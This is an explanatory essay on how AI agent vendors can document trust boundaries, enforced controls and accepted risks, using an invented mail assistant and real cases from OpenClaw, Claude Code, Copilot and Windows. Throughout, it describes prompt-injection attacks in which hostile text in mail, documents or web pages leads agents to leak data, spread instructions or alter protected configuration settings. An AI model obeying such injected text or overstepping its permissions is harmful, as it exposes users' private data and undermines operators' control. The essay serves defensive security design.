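# Documenting the security contract of AI products: trust boundaries, accepted risks and what users are told

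## What a security contract is and why AI agents need one

A security contract is a vendor's published statement of what a product protects and against whom, what it leaves unprotected, and who bears the remaining risk. Software companies and standards bodies have issued such statements for decades under other names, such as "servicing criteria" and "security considerations". A security contract is a technical description, unlike the terms of service, which settle legal rights between a company and its customers. A reader can use a good one to work out in advance whether a particular incident would be a failure of the product or a risk the vendor had disclosed.

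This section is about AI agents, which are systems that use tools to take actions such as reading files, browsing, sending mail or running commands. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with other cyber agencies (six in total, from five countries), lists the usual parts of an agent: a central large language model, which is the text-predicting system behind chatbots, connected to external tools, data sources, a memory and a planning component. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That advice is hard to reconcile with products whose main attraction is that they work in people's own mail and files.

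### An assistant that reads the mail

Suppose an assistant can read and search one person's email and send replies, and each morning its owner asks for a summary of the messages that arrived overnight. One of those messages, from a stranger, includes a passage telling the assistant to send recent invoices to an outside address. If the model treats that passage as an instruction, it sends the invoices, even though the owner only asked for the usual summary and nobody stole a password.

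This is prompt injection, in which a model treats an attacker's text as instructions. It is direct when the attacker types into the system, as any member of the public can with a shop's customer-service bot. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent reads for someone else, as in the mailbox example. Indirect injection is the greater worry with agents because the attacker needs no account or access, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. The six agencies describe a similar case, in which prompts hidden in phishing emails lead a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. They note that web search exposes agents to the same kind of attack.

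The assistant's vendor now has to decide what to promise. It needs a threat model, a statement of which attackers, with which powers, the product is meant to withstand. Strangers who can send mail surely belong in it; a thief holding the owner's unlocked laptop probably does not. Some ways to come to harm will survive whatever the vendor builds. If the vendor intends to fix one of them and publishes it meanwhile, it is a known issue. If the vendor ships with it and does not promise to remove it, it is an accepted risk. A first draft of the contract might look like this:

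| Question | Answer for the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| What does the product protect? | No mail goes to an address outside the owner's contacts until the owner confirms it. The mail program checks this, not the model. |
| Against whom? | Anyone who can send the owner a message, but nobody who is already logged in as the owner. |
| What does it leave unprotected? | The accuracy of summaries and drafts, which a hostile message can distort, and replies to people already in the contacts. |
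| Who bears the rest? | The owner, who has to read drafts before relying on them. The vendor repairs any way around the address check. |

The first answer is a promise the vendor can keep, because it rests on an enforced control, a limit that code imposes whatever the model does. In the third, the vendor admits a problem it has not fixed. A reader used to ordinary software might ask why the vendor doesn't fix it and delete that line.

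### Why no patch closes the class

The natural comparison is with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old flaw in programs that query databases. An attacker types database commands into a form field, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database engine, which runs them. Parameterised queries fix this completely. The program sends the command and the user's input to the engine separately, so the engine can never interpret the input as a command, whatever it contains.

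David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. SQL injection can be fixed because a database engine handles commands and data differently, so there is a separation to enforce. A language model has no such separation. It receives the vendor's instructions, the owner's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and it predicts the next token from all of them.

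Developers can label the email as data, train the model to rank instructions above anything in the data that resembles one, or run a detector over incoming text. David C regards all three as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. These model-level defences depend on a model recognising an attack, so none of them works every time. Blocking known phrases works worst, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. Simon Willison, a developer who has followed the subject since 2022, summarises an experiment that supports the doubts about labels in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models gave more weight to the style of a passage than to the tags marking whose text it was.

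David C prefers the older category of the confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers can only make an attack less likely and less harmful. They should judge the possible harm by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. With the mail assistant's tools, an attacker could read the whole mailbox and write to anyone in the owner's name.

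This leads to a design rule that David C takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that followed the rule could not open the invoices while reading a stranger's message, because the stranger cannot open them. It would also be a poor assistant, because people want it to read strangers' mail and then act on it with the owner's powers. Much of the accepted risk in agent products comes from vendors relaxing this rule to keep the product useful.

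Two cases that Willison recorded in July 2026 show how a flaw in a rule differs from the general weakness. Anthropic had used code to restrict the browsing tool in its Claude chat product to a narrow set of web addresses. Ayush Paul found a gap in the restriction that let a hostile site extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by removing the exception in the rule that had allowed it. In the other case, Håkon Måløy reported to Microsoft that hidden instructions in a document could steer its Copilot assistant in Word, and that Copilot could copy them into new documents, spreading the attack. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before publication but still had no mitigation for the whole class of attacks. The difficulty lay in the feature itself, which relies on a model reading a document in order to act on its contents.

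### How good the defences have become

Model-level defences have improved a great deal, and a security contract that ignored this would overstate the risk. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model. About 6,000 attempts failed, as Willison reported in June 2026. In August Anthropic published figures for auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks the agent's actions. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 indirect injection scenarios against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded. In another test, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of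 the commands.

These results do not guarantee security. Even if all 720 attempts were independent and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is larger because the attempts came from only 72 scenarios. The same calculation for 6,000 failed attacks gives an upper limit of 0.05%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 10,000 hostile emails could expect five to work, and sending them would cost almost nothing. These calculations also assume that future attacks will resemble past ones, but attackers have good reason to change their methods.

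Within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, the researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on auto mode that succeeded, by his own count, 80% of the time. Willison first classified it as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction. The model had never followed an attacker's instructions; it had run ordinary-looking commands in an environment that the attacker had prepared. Rehberger's result therefore does not contradict the 720 failures. But malicious code still runs on the user's machine, and a contract that promised only resistance to prompt injection would not have covered this attack.

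People who work on prompt injection differ in how optimistic they sound. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic telling an audience that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a foundation that publishes rankings of software risks, called it an "unresolved problem" of generative AI's architecture. The Australian Signals Directorate went further in September, saying that it cannot be fixed and urging controls in the harness, the software around the model (iTnews, *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*). NIST, the US standards institute, argues more generally in a study that no finite set of safety rules can hold against every possible adversarial prompt. According to CADE's *NIST study questions limits of fixed AI safety guardrails*, the institute added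 that AI systems can still be secure if their operators keep testing them and limit what a successful attack can do.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Wu was discussing how often attacks succeed and the agencies were discussing whether anyone can rule them out. A product can have an attack success rate near zero and still offer no guarantee against attacks, and its vendor needs a way to publish both facts.

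OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) provides part of a security contract. The company concedes that some network features carry risks that "aren't yet fully addressed" by the industry's mitigations. It offers an optional mode that disables or restricts the features through which data could leak. For example, browsing uses stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI says most users do not need this mode. In contract terms, the few who turn it on get an enforced control, while for everyone else OpenAI accepts the risk and labels it in the product.

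### Contracts older than AI

Microsoft has published its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* since September 2018 to tell researchers and customers how it decides which reported flaws get a security update. Microsoft asks whether the flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to meet the bar for servicing. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance where commercially reasonable. If either answer is no, it will by default consider the flaw for the next version of Windows, though it reserves the right to make exceptions.

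Microsoft defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. It names ten for Windows and gives each a goal. For example, an ordinary process must not be able to tamper with the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft also names components that people commonly mistake for boundaries. An administrator who reaches the kernel has not crossed a boundary, because administrators already control the machine's security and can turn its protections off. Anything Microsoft has not named is also, by default, not a boundary.

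Microsoft also lists "defense-in-depth" features, which help against a threat but have limits by design. One is User Account Control, the consent prompt shown before a system-wide change. Microsoft does not promise to fix bypasses of this prompt and pays no bounties for them.

A vendor can fairly put model-level defences against injection on this last list only where an enforced control stands behind the model. These defences help, but they are limited by design, and no honest vendor can promise to repair every bypass. Microsoft tolerates bypasses of defence-in-depth features because, it argues, they pose no direct risk by themselves. The attacker must also breach a real boundary or find some other way in, such as tricking the user. That is not always true of agents. Without its address check, the mail assistant would rely on the model's judgement alone to stop a stranger's message from making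 it send mail, so an attacker would need only to bypass the model's defences.

The internet's standards bodies have a similar practice. They publish standards in a numbered series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs, and every RFC must contain a section on security considerations. An early draft guideline from the IETF (1997), the body that develops the standards, aimed for readers to understand the threats, the ways to mitigate them and the residual risks. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), known as RFC 3552, turned that aim into requirements. RFC authors must describe which attacks are out of scope and why. They must also state which in-scope attacks the protocol protects against and which it is susceptible to. They should also describe the risk to the user or operator that remains after all mitigations are in place.

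The uncomfortable part of a security contract is writing down the attacks that still work. Rescorla and Korver use SMTP, the protocol that carries email, as an example. The original specification had no security section. Its successor described SMTP mail as "inherently insecure", since even fairly casual users can forge a sender, and pointed readers to digital signatures on the messages themselves. The flaw remained, but people building on email could now read where the protection had to come from.

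Rescorla and Korver also require authors who recommend running a protocol over another secure layer to specify which protections that layer is expected to provide. A vendor who advises customers to run an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access, should be just as specific about what the sandbox blocks.

The standard threat model in RFC 3552 assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network, but that the computers at either end have not been compromised. The second assumption fails in a new way for AI agents, because text arriving over the network can redirect the system that receives it. A message can contain an attack even when its sender is correctly identified and it arrives unaltered over an encrypted connection.

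### Who reads the document

Of the contract's readers, users need the least text and need it soonest. Someone using a mail assistant wants to know what could happen to their mailbox and what to check before pressing send. OpenAI's position is that people should be able to decide for themselves whether to use its riskier features, but that choice means little unless they have the facts when they make it.

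Administrators decide for hundreds or thousands of people, so they need to know which limits are enforced controls and which are model-level defences, what the default settings are, and which of them they can change. OpenAI lets workspace administrators choose which connected apps, and which actions within each app, stay available in its restricted mode. To choose well, they need a list of the actions that could send data out. David C warns those who own the risk in an organisation that no product or appliance will remove it, and that a language model may be the wrong choice if the system cannot tolerate the risk that remains.

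Security researchers use the contract as a specification to test against. Before spending weeks on an attack, they want to know whether the vendor would consider it a breach of the contract. Microsoft's ten goals are precise enough for researchers to judge this, unlike a general statement such as "We take prompt injection seriously."

Courts are the last to read a security contract, after somebody has lost money or data. Neither Microsoft nor Rescorla and Korver wrote for judges, but a judge would presumably want to establish what the vendor knew and had told its customers by the day of the harm. Dates and old versions are therefore valuable. If a vendor overwrites its security page without recording the change, both sides are left arguing over what it used to contain. Microsoft's page ends with a revision history, which shows that the company added the exclusion for administrators in January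 2019.

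## Drawing the trust boundary

The draft contract for the mail assistant draws a trust boundary around the owner's contacts. Replies to those contacts can go out, but the mail program holds anything else until the owner confirms it. A trust boundary is where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and something must check them. The vendor found this boundary by imagining one attack, in which a stranger asks for the invoices. It has to find the others too, because a promise about outgoing mail does little to protect the invoices if they can leave through a web link.

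### Making the inventory

The vendor begins by listing the parties who can influence the agent. For a mail assistant, these are the owner, the owner's contacts, strangers, the operators of websites it opens, the makers of any add-on tools, and the company that supplies the model. The model itself also belongs on the list because a stranger's text can redirect it. The program around it should therefore treat the model's requests with much the same suspicion as a stranger's.

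The next part is the assets, meaning whatever someone could lose. They include the mailbox and the owner's passwords and, less obviously, the ability to write in the owner's name and the accuracy of the summaries the owner relies on.

The channels, or routes by which text reaches the model, need the most care. They include attachments, quoted replies, web pages, tool output and any notes the agent saved earlier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that develop advanced models, warns about the last two in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). It points out that a tool's output goes straight into the model's context, so a compromised tool can inject instructions as well as run malicious code. Saved notes are a problem because an agent can keep acting on a false premise in its memory long after the message that planted it is gone.

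The last list covers the actions the agent can take, including some that seem only to read data. For example, opening a link sends a request to somebody's server, and the address in that request can carry data out.

Once the lists are complete, the vendor records what protects each place where a channel or an action crosses from one party to another, and labels that protection an enforced control, a model-level defence or a user's approval. If the label is unclear, the vendor can usually settle it by assuming that the model does exactly what an attacker wants. Any limit that still holds is an enforced control. A filter that deletes known attack phrases from incoming mail fails this test even though it is ordinary code, because it does not limit what the model does once a reworded attack gets through. Claude Code's auto mode also fails, because the classifier that blocks dangerous actions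 is itself a model and can misjudge them.

### Why only enforced controls support a flat promise

A vendor can write "this never happens" about a control enforced in code because any failure is a defect. A researcher can demonstrate the defect, the vendor can repair it, and the promise then holds again. A model-level defence fails some of the time even when it works as designed, so the vendor can honestly state only a measured failure rate.

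A user's approval is harder to classify because it has two parts. Code determines whether the product stops to ask, which can be an enforced control. The user then decides whether to approve the action, and may decide badly. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study of auto mode let a clearly dangerous command through. The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but it also worries that users will click through the prompts, creating an "illusion of oversight". The vendor can therefore promise that the product will ask and will describe the action accurately, but not that an approved action will be harmless.

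Enforced controls can be more sophisticated than a list of allowed addresses. The Forum describes CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a small program. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. The interpreter applies the security rules itself, so text in an email can't silently change which commands run. The Forum accepts that enforced controls alone may limit usefulness too much, and suggests adding classifiers and other probabilistic defences. A contract can list both kinds of defence if it describes them in different terms.

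### The mail assistant, crossing by crossing

Suppose the assistant now reads messages, opens the links in them and sends replies. The vendor's working table might look like this:

| What crosses the boundary | Protection | Kind | What the vendor can promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request from the owner to the assistant | The mail program accepts tasks only from a logged-in owner | Enforced control | Nobody else can set the assistant a task through its own interface |
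| A message from anyone to the model | The program labels the message as data, and a detector screens it | Model-level defence | A measured attack success rate, with the date and the test |
| A request from the model to open a link | The program fetches only addresses already in a public index, and without the owner's logins | Enforced control | The assistant opens only public addresses and never opens them as the owner |
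| The text of a web page to the model | A second model with no tools reads the page and passes on a summary | Enforced control on the tools, model-level defence on the summary | The model that reads the page cannot send mail, but its summary may mislead |
| A reply from the model to someone outside the contacts | The program holds the reply until the owner confirms the address | Enforced hold, then the user's approval | No such reply leaves unconfirmed |
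| A reply from the model to a contact | The model's training to ignore instructions found in mail | Model-level defence | Nothing firm, so this is an accepted risk |
| A change by the model to the contacts or settings | The program gives the model no means of making one | Enforced control | The assistant cannot alter who counts as a contact |

The rest of the table depends on the last row, which was missing from the draft contract. If the model could add contacts, an attacker could get it to add him and then receive the invoices in an ordinary reply. The same could happen without an attack on the model if the mail program automatically saves every correspondent, as many do. One confirmed reply to a stranger would then put that stranger inside the boundary permanently. The vendor could avoid this by checking addresses against a separate list that only the owner can edit.

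In the row on links, the vendor should promise exactly what the code checks, which is that every address the assistant opens was already in the index. It should not promise that no private data can leave through a link, because an attacker who owns several indexed public pages could still learn a little from which of them the assistant opens.

Replies to contacts remain the weakest point. The draft listed them as unprotected in half a sentence, which doesn't make clear that a contact, or anyone who has taken over a contact's account, might obtain information that a stranger can't. The Frontier Model Forum uses a similar email agent to illustrate what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. It describes a proposal to forbid agents from having all three at once, and gives three ways to limit a mail agent: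 process mail only from trusted senders, restrict how much of the inbox it can reach, or let it write only to approved recipients. The invented assistant uses a version of the third, because its owner wants it to read strangers' mail and search old mail, so private data could still leave in messages to approved recipients.

### OpenClaw trusts its operator and distrusts its model

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Its central process, the gateway, holds the credentials and routes messages and commands. In the project's *Security Policy* (SECURITY.md in its code repository), the maintainers trust the host machine, anyone who can edit the configuration, anyone who has logged in to the gateway, and any plugin the operator installs. They do not trust the model and tell readers to assume that injected text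 can manipulate it, so protection has to come from the login system, tool policy, the sandbox and command approval.

The maintainers therefore reject a report of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past one of those boundaries. In February 2026, OpenClaw's list of exclusions included "Prompt injection attacks" with no such condition. The newer rule is an improvement because a researcher who uses an injection to escape the sandbox now has a valid finding, which the old wording would have let the maintainers dismiss.

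Much of OpenClaw's *Security trust model* is admirably specific. It lists each control beside a common misreading of it. For instance, a session key selects a conversation but does not authorise anyone to see it. Everyone who can message an agent shares that agent's powers, and by default an agent outside the sandbox can read the transcripts of every session on the gateway. The maintainers tell people who do not trust one another to run separate gateways. An office manager could work out from this, before installing OpenClaw, that a shared gateway is wrong for a team with confidential personnel files.

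OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains that sandboxing is off by default and that commands run on the host machine without prompts. The maintainers regard this as a deliberate convenience for a single trusted operator. However, they also name the model as untrusted, and the default settings put no barrier between it and the machine's command line. If a web page gets the model to run a harmful command on a default installation, the published rules don't count this as a vulnerability, because the attacker has not bypassed a login, broken a policy or escaped a sandbox.

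This arrangement can reasonably be defended, since OpenClaw is free software for people who want a capable personal agent, and its maintainers disclose the default prominently. An operator who turns the sandbox on also gets substantial protection. In the standard Docker configuration, the sandbox has no network access, a read-only system and no administrator rights, and OpenClaw rejects attempts to run a command on the host instead. But the operator has to know that this step is necessary, and the project has published conflicting descriptions of the defaults. In May 2026, OpenClaw's trust site stated that "Nothing is out of scope" and that commands were denied by default unless the operator had allowed them. OpenClaw's documentation that month gave the opposite default for commands. In October, the maintainers wrote in OpenClaw's *Security* that the product ships with "conservative defaults"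 and that people who keep them are in good shape. Those defaults restrict who can message the agent, but not what a hostile web page can make it do.

The maintainers also can't publish a single attack success rate for OpenClaw, because each operator chooses the model. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, which succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rate for harmful actions alone could be higher. The maintainers recommend a strong model as the first and easiest layer to add, backed by enforced limits against any damage the operator could not accept.

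A second gap concerns memory. The maintainers treat the agent's memory files as trusted and exclude reports that require write access to them, because anyone who can edit those files is already inside the boundary. But the agent can write files in its workspace, and the maintainers do not trust the model that directs it. A prompt injection could therefore lead the model to leave text in a file that a later session reads as trusted. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) makes the related point that OpenClaw's permission prompts do not settle whether the model should trust a workspace file once its contents are in the context. If the maintainers had listed memory among the channels, they would have had to record that an untrusted party can write to it even though the agent reads it as trusted.

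### A boundary that OpenClaw did repair

Under the rule on reports, OpenClaw's maintainers have still treated at least one flaw that a prompt-injected model could exploit as a vulnerability. OpenClaw gives the model a tool for changing the gateway's configuration, and a guard is meant to stop the model from changing settings reserved for the operator. In April 2026 the maintainers disclosed that the guard did not protect several of these settings, including the sandbox policy, the choice of plugins and the gateway's login settings. According to OSV's *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, an injected model with access to the tool could save changes to them. The maintainers rated the flaw medium and blocked a longer list of settings in version 2026.4.20.

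In the following month's advisory, OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the maintainers explained that they had updated the longer list by hand and it had fallen behind as the configuration grew. Version 2026.4.23 replaced it with a short list of settings the model may change, such as those for its own prompts. The gateway blocks the model from changing any other setting, so new settings are protected by default.

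This time the maintainers rated the flaw high. They reasoned that their security model treats the AI model as untrusted and that the guard is the explicit boundary between the model and the operator. An injection had crossed that boundary, so they fixed the flaw. The fix probably matters less on a default installation, where the model can already run commands as the operator and may be able to reach the configuration file without the tool. It matters most to operators who have restricted the command line and rely on the model being unable to lift the restriction.

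OpenClaw has many such trust boundaries. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts 470 advisories for the project into ten architectural layers, from the channels where messages arrive to the rules for running commands. It attributes attacks that chain across layers to trust decisions spread over many components. If the project states that the model is untrusted, all of those components have to treat it that way, and the configuration guard was only one of them.

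### How Anthropic reworded Claude Code's directory limit

Claude Code works in a folder on the user's computer and can run commands through Bash, a command-line shell. Users will naturally want to know whether it can damage files outside that folder. Anthropic has changed the wording of its answer considerably since 2025.

On 8 October 2025, Anthropic told users in *How we approach security* that Claude Code could write only to the folder where it was started and its subfolders, and needed explicit permission to modify anything in the folders above. It described writing as "strictly confined to the project scope, creating a clear security boundary". By the end of that month, Anthropic had added an optional sandbox for Bash commands to its list of protections but kept the claim about writing. It was still using the October wording in June 2026.

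By 24 August Anthropic had removed the phrase "clear security boundary". It now made the claim only for Manual mode, in which the user approves actions, and disclosed that auto mode reads files outside the folder without asking. In the still plainer copy of 24 November, Anthropic explains that in Manual mode Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder. This limit is only a prompt, so once the user approves a Bash command, that command can write to any folder the user's account can write to. Users who want Bash commands restricted at the operating-system level need to turn on the sandbox.

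The October wording left room for approvals with the phrase "without explicit permission", so it was not simply false. But "strictly confined" describes an enforced control, and most readers would have understood it that way. Someone who approves a command to build a program probably doesn't think they are also allowing it to write in every other folder. A dispute over Claude Code's trust dialog, in which a user declares a folder trusted before the agent works in it, also concerns how much a user authorizes with one click.

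Anthropic did enforce part of the older claim. In August 2025 it disclosed an already repaired flaw in how Claude Code compared folder names, which could give access to files outside the working folder (GitLab, *Claude Code Research Preview has a Path Restriction Bypass*, 2025). Six months later it disclosed another flaw, which let an attacker's text cause writes outside the folder without asking the user for permission (GitLab, *Claude Code has a Path Restriction Bypass via ZSH Clobber*, 2026). Anthropic treated both as vulnerabilities. Even before it published the November wording, it acted in line with it by repairing failures to ask for permission while leaving the user responsible for the consequences of approved commands.

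Anthropic also revised other entries, replacing claims about outcomes with descriptions of the mechanism, which a researcher can test. In June it listed a "command blocklist" that blocked web-fetching commands such as curl by default. By August it described those commands as needing approval and told users how to add a rule that blocked them completely. In November it added that such a rule matches the command as written, and referred anyone who needs a network limit that doesn't depend on the command's text to the sandbox. The software may have changed along with these descriptions, so the revisions do not show that protection became weaker.

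Documentation can use the stronger language for the sandbox, within limits, because the operating system enforces it. Anthropic notes that every process a sandboxed command starts inherits the same restrictions. The sandbox's network filter checks the name of the site a command requests but does not inspect encrypted traffic, so it cannot detect what data is sent to a permitted site. The University of Vermont notes, in guidance updated in August 2026, that the sandbox governs Bash commands but not Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, which follows separate permission rules. Users cannot override a prohibition that an administrator sets in those rules, but they can expand what the sandbox lets commands read. Both controls are enforced, but an administrator who wants to keep a file from Claude altogether has to know what each one covers and who can change it.

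### Dividing the duties

One imaginary vendor runs the whole mail assistant. A real agent may combine one company's model with another's harness and tools from a dozen more, so somebody has to answer for each protection. In its June 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum assigns roles to five groups:

- **Developers** of the underlying models can anticipate how others will use them, assess the general risks and help with safeguards further down the chain. They also have continuing work to do against prompt injection and memory poisoning.
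- **Deployers**, who offer the agent to users, can supply the conventional controls: sandboxes, minimal access rights, monitoring, checks on inputs and outputs, and audit logs where appropriate.
- **Tool and harness providers** supply components that others build into agents.
- **Third parties**, such as merchants and websites, may be able to detect how much authority a visiting agent has.
- **Users** decide what to use the agent for and which permissions to give it.

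The brief defines tool and harness providers but assigns them no duty. This omission is curious because the Forum warns that agents can inherit weaknesses from their tools that the AI developer doesn't know about. The Forum also stresses the importance of giving users the knowledge to manage agents safely, but doesn't say who should provide it. It presents the brief as a preliminary overview, and most of the brief's verbs are "can" and "may", so a vendor could follow it closely and still leave no one responsible for a protection.

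This happens with Claude Code's connections to outside tools, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to data and software. Each connection goes through a program called an MCP server. Anthropic reviews connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but does not security-audit or manage any MCP server. It encourages users to write their own servers or choose providers they trust. The Forum assigns those providers no duties, and few users could audit a server themselves. Anthropic's disclaimer is clear, and users can act on it by connecting fewer tools, but someone who sees a connector in the official directory could easily assume that somebody has checked its security.

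A duty can also be overlooked when one company describes another's product. NVIDIA says in its documentation of OpenClaw's controls that OpenClaw "detects and neutralizes prompt injection attempts before they reach the agent". The mechanisms it lists are mostly pattern matching and markers around untrusted text, which are model-level defences by the test above. OpenClaw's maintainers tell operators to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage, and they make no claim like NVIDIA's. A deployer who relied on NVIDIA's sentence might never turn on the sandbox that the maintainers expect the operator to configure. After an incident, each company could then point to someone else's document.

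Anthropic handles the handover of responsibility better in its description of cloud sessions. When Anthropic hosts the session, it supplies an isolated virtual machine and limits network access by default. When an organisation runs sessions on its own infrastructure, it becomes responsible for isolation, outgoing network traffic and the credentials for its code. Anthropic is equally direct about GitHub, where many customers keep their code. GitHub applies the customer's own protection rules to determine which branches a session can update, and a rule that the customer's access can bypass won't stop the session either. An administrator who reads this will know which settings to check.

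The mail assistant's link check relies on a public index that another company probably runs. If the index wrongly lists an address, the assistant may open a page it should have refused. The owner can't inspect the index and has no agreement with the company behind it, so the vendor should take responsibility for that failure in the contract and settle the matter with its supplier separately.

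## Stating the accepted risks and measuring them

The row on replies to contacts in the mail assistant's boundary table contains no firm promise. The vendor is honest in calling this an accepted risk, but the owner still doesn't know what could be lost, how often attacks work or whether any setting would prevent them.

### The parts of an entry

An entry should first describe the harm the reader could suffer. "One of your contacts could obtain your old invoices" is clearer than "Prompt injection remains possible", because most owners have never heard of prompt injection. The entry should then name the settings the risk depends on. Many agent risks exist only while a particular feature is on, and a reader who knows which one can turn it off.

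The vendor then lists the controls that reduce the risk and marks each one as enforced or model-level. For the model-level controls, it should also report how many attempts the testers made, how many succeeded, the version tested, the date, and how hard the attacker tried.

The entry also has to state who bears the loss if an attack succeeds, and what would end the acceptance. Vendors can easily forget the end condition, and without it a risk accepted for a three-month preview can stay in the product for years. For example, the vendor might end the acceptance by withdrawing the feature if attacks become more successful, or by deleting the entry once an enforced control has made the attack impossible.

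Users of Claude Code's auto mode have to combine two Anthropic announcements to get a complete entry of this kind. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the preview, warned that the classifier "may still allow some risky actions", for example when the user's intent is ambiguous or when Claude knows too little about the environment. Developers can act on that warning by giving clearer instructions and describing which systems are sensitive. The later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gave the attack success rates and advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally.

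### Accepted risks and known issues

The vendor intends to fix a known issue, so its entry needs the affected versions, a workaround and the status of the fix. Users will wait for a patch that isn't coming if the vendor lists prompt injection as a known issue. A vendor that lists an ordinary bug as an accepted risk excuses itself from a repair it could make.

The vendor can usually tell a known issue from an accepted risk by asking whether the flaw breaks a promise in the contract. Suppose the contract for a mail assistant promises that no reply goes to a stranger without confirmation, but the assistant sometimes skips that step when a reply has several recipients. This is a known issue until the vendor repairs it. If a contact's message causes the model to quote an old invoice in its reply, that is an accepted risk, because the contract makes no promise about replies to contacts.

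An entry can move from one list to the other. If the vendor later builds a control that stops private text from leaving in replies, and promises that it works, any way around that control becomes a bug.

### One full entry

Here is how the mail assistant's vendor might write up the risk. The figures are invented, like the assistant.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| What can happen | A message can lead the assistant to include private information from your mailbox in a reply to one of your contacts. Someone who has broken into a contact's account could use this to obtain invoices, addresses or travel plans. You cannot recall a reply once it has gone. |
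| When it applies | Whenever "Reply to contacts automatically" is on. It is on by default. |
| What reduces it | Enforced: if you turn that setting off, the assistant saves drafts and only you can send them. Model-level: the model's training, and a detector that screens incoming mail. |
| Test result | In October 2026 an outside firm made 20 attempts in each of 60 scenarios against version 4.1 with default settings. Its testers could revise an attack after seeing it fail. Six of the 1,200 attempts succeeded (0.5%), in 3 of the 60 scenarios. |
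| Who bears the loss | You bear the consequences of what a contact learns from a reply. We answer for any reply that leaves without your approval while the setting is off. |
| What would end this | We will turn automatic replies off by default if a repeat of the test breaks more than 6 scenarios, or if we confirm a theft by this route. We will delete this entry when the mail program itself can keep private text out of replies. |

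The vendor had no drafts-only setting when it drew up its boundary table. It added one because owners reading the entry would otherwise have learned of a danger they could do nothing about.

### Microsoft's warning about agents in Windows

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) is a support page for a Windows setting that lets agents such as Copilot Actions work on a person's files and apps in the background. Microsoft warns that hostile text in a document or an app's interface can override an agent's instructions, and that the agent might then send data out or install malware. It recommends that people read the page and "understand the security implications of enabling an agent on your computer".

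Critics objected that Microsoft doesn't say what users could know or do to be safe, and they are largely right. Someone who reads the whole page will learn that injection exists, but not how to recognise a hostile document or what kinds of tasks or files to avoid. On a shared computer, the warning may also not reach everyone affected, because only an administrator can turn the setting on, and doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the machine, including people who have never seen the page.

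Microsoft answered part of the criticism in December 2025. On newer preview builds, Windows asks before an agent accesses files in six folders (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos), and users can permanently refuse a particular agent. On earlier builds, users limited access to those folders by turning the whole setting off. The new refusal is a useful, enforced control, but the choice covers all six folders together. Files from strangers tend to arrive in Downloads, and people keep private files in Documents, so a single approval gives the agent access to both a likely source of an attack and its likely target. Microsoft describes no limit on where the agent can then send what it has read.

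There is a good case for Microsoft too. The setting is off by default and in preview for Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test unfinished software. It has no AI capabilities of its own, but creates a separate account and workspace for each agent, with its own permissions and a limited view of what the user is doing. An agent running under the user's own account could typically access everything the user can, so the setting protects anyone determined to run one. Microsoft also admitted plainly that the feature could end in a malware infection, though a vendor that disclosed less would probably have attracted less criticism.

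The page's weakness is its organisation. Under "Known Issues", Microsoft lists a computer that won't sleep while Copilot has an active conversation, a confusing message at shutdown, and leftover user profiles that it is working to clean up. Prompt injection is rightly absent from that list, since Microsoft has not promised to fix it. But the page has no matching list of accepted risks, so the warning about prompt injection sits in an introductory passage on why security matters, where an administrator who went straight to the known issues would miss it.

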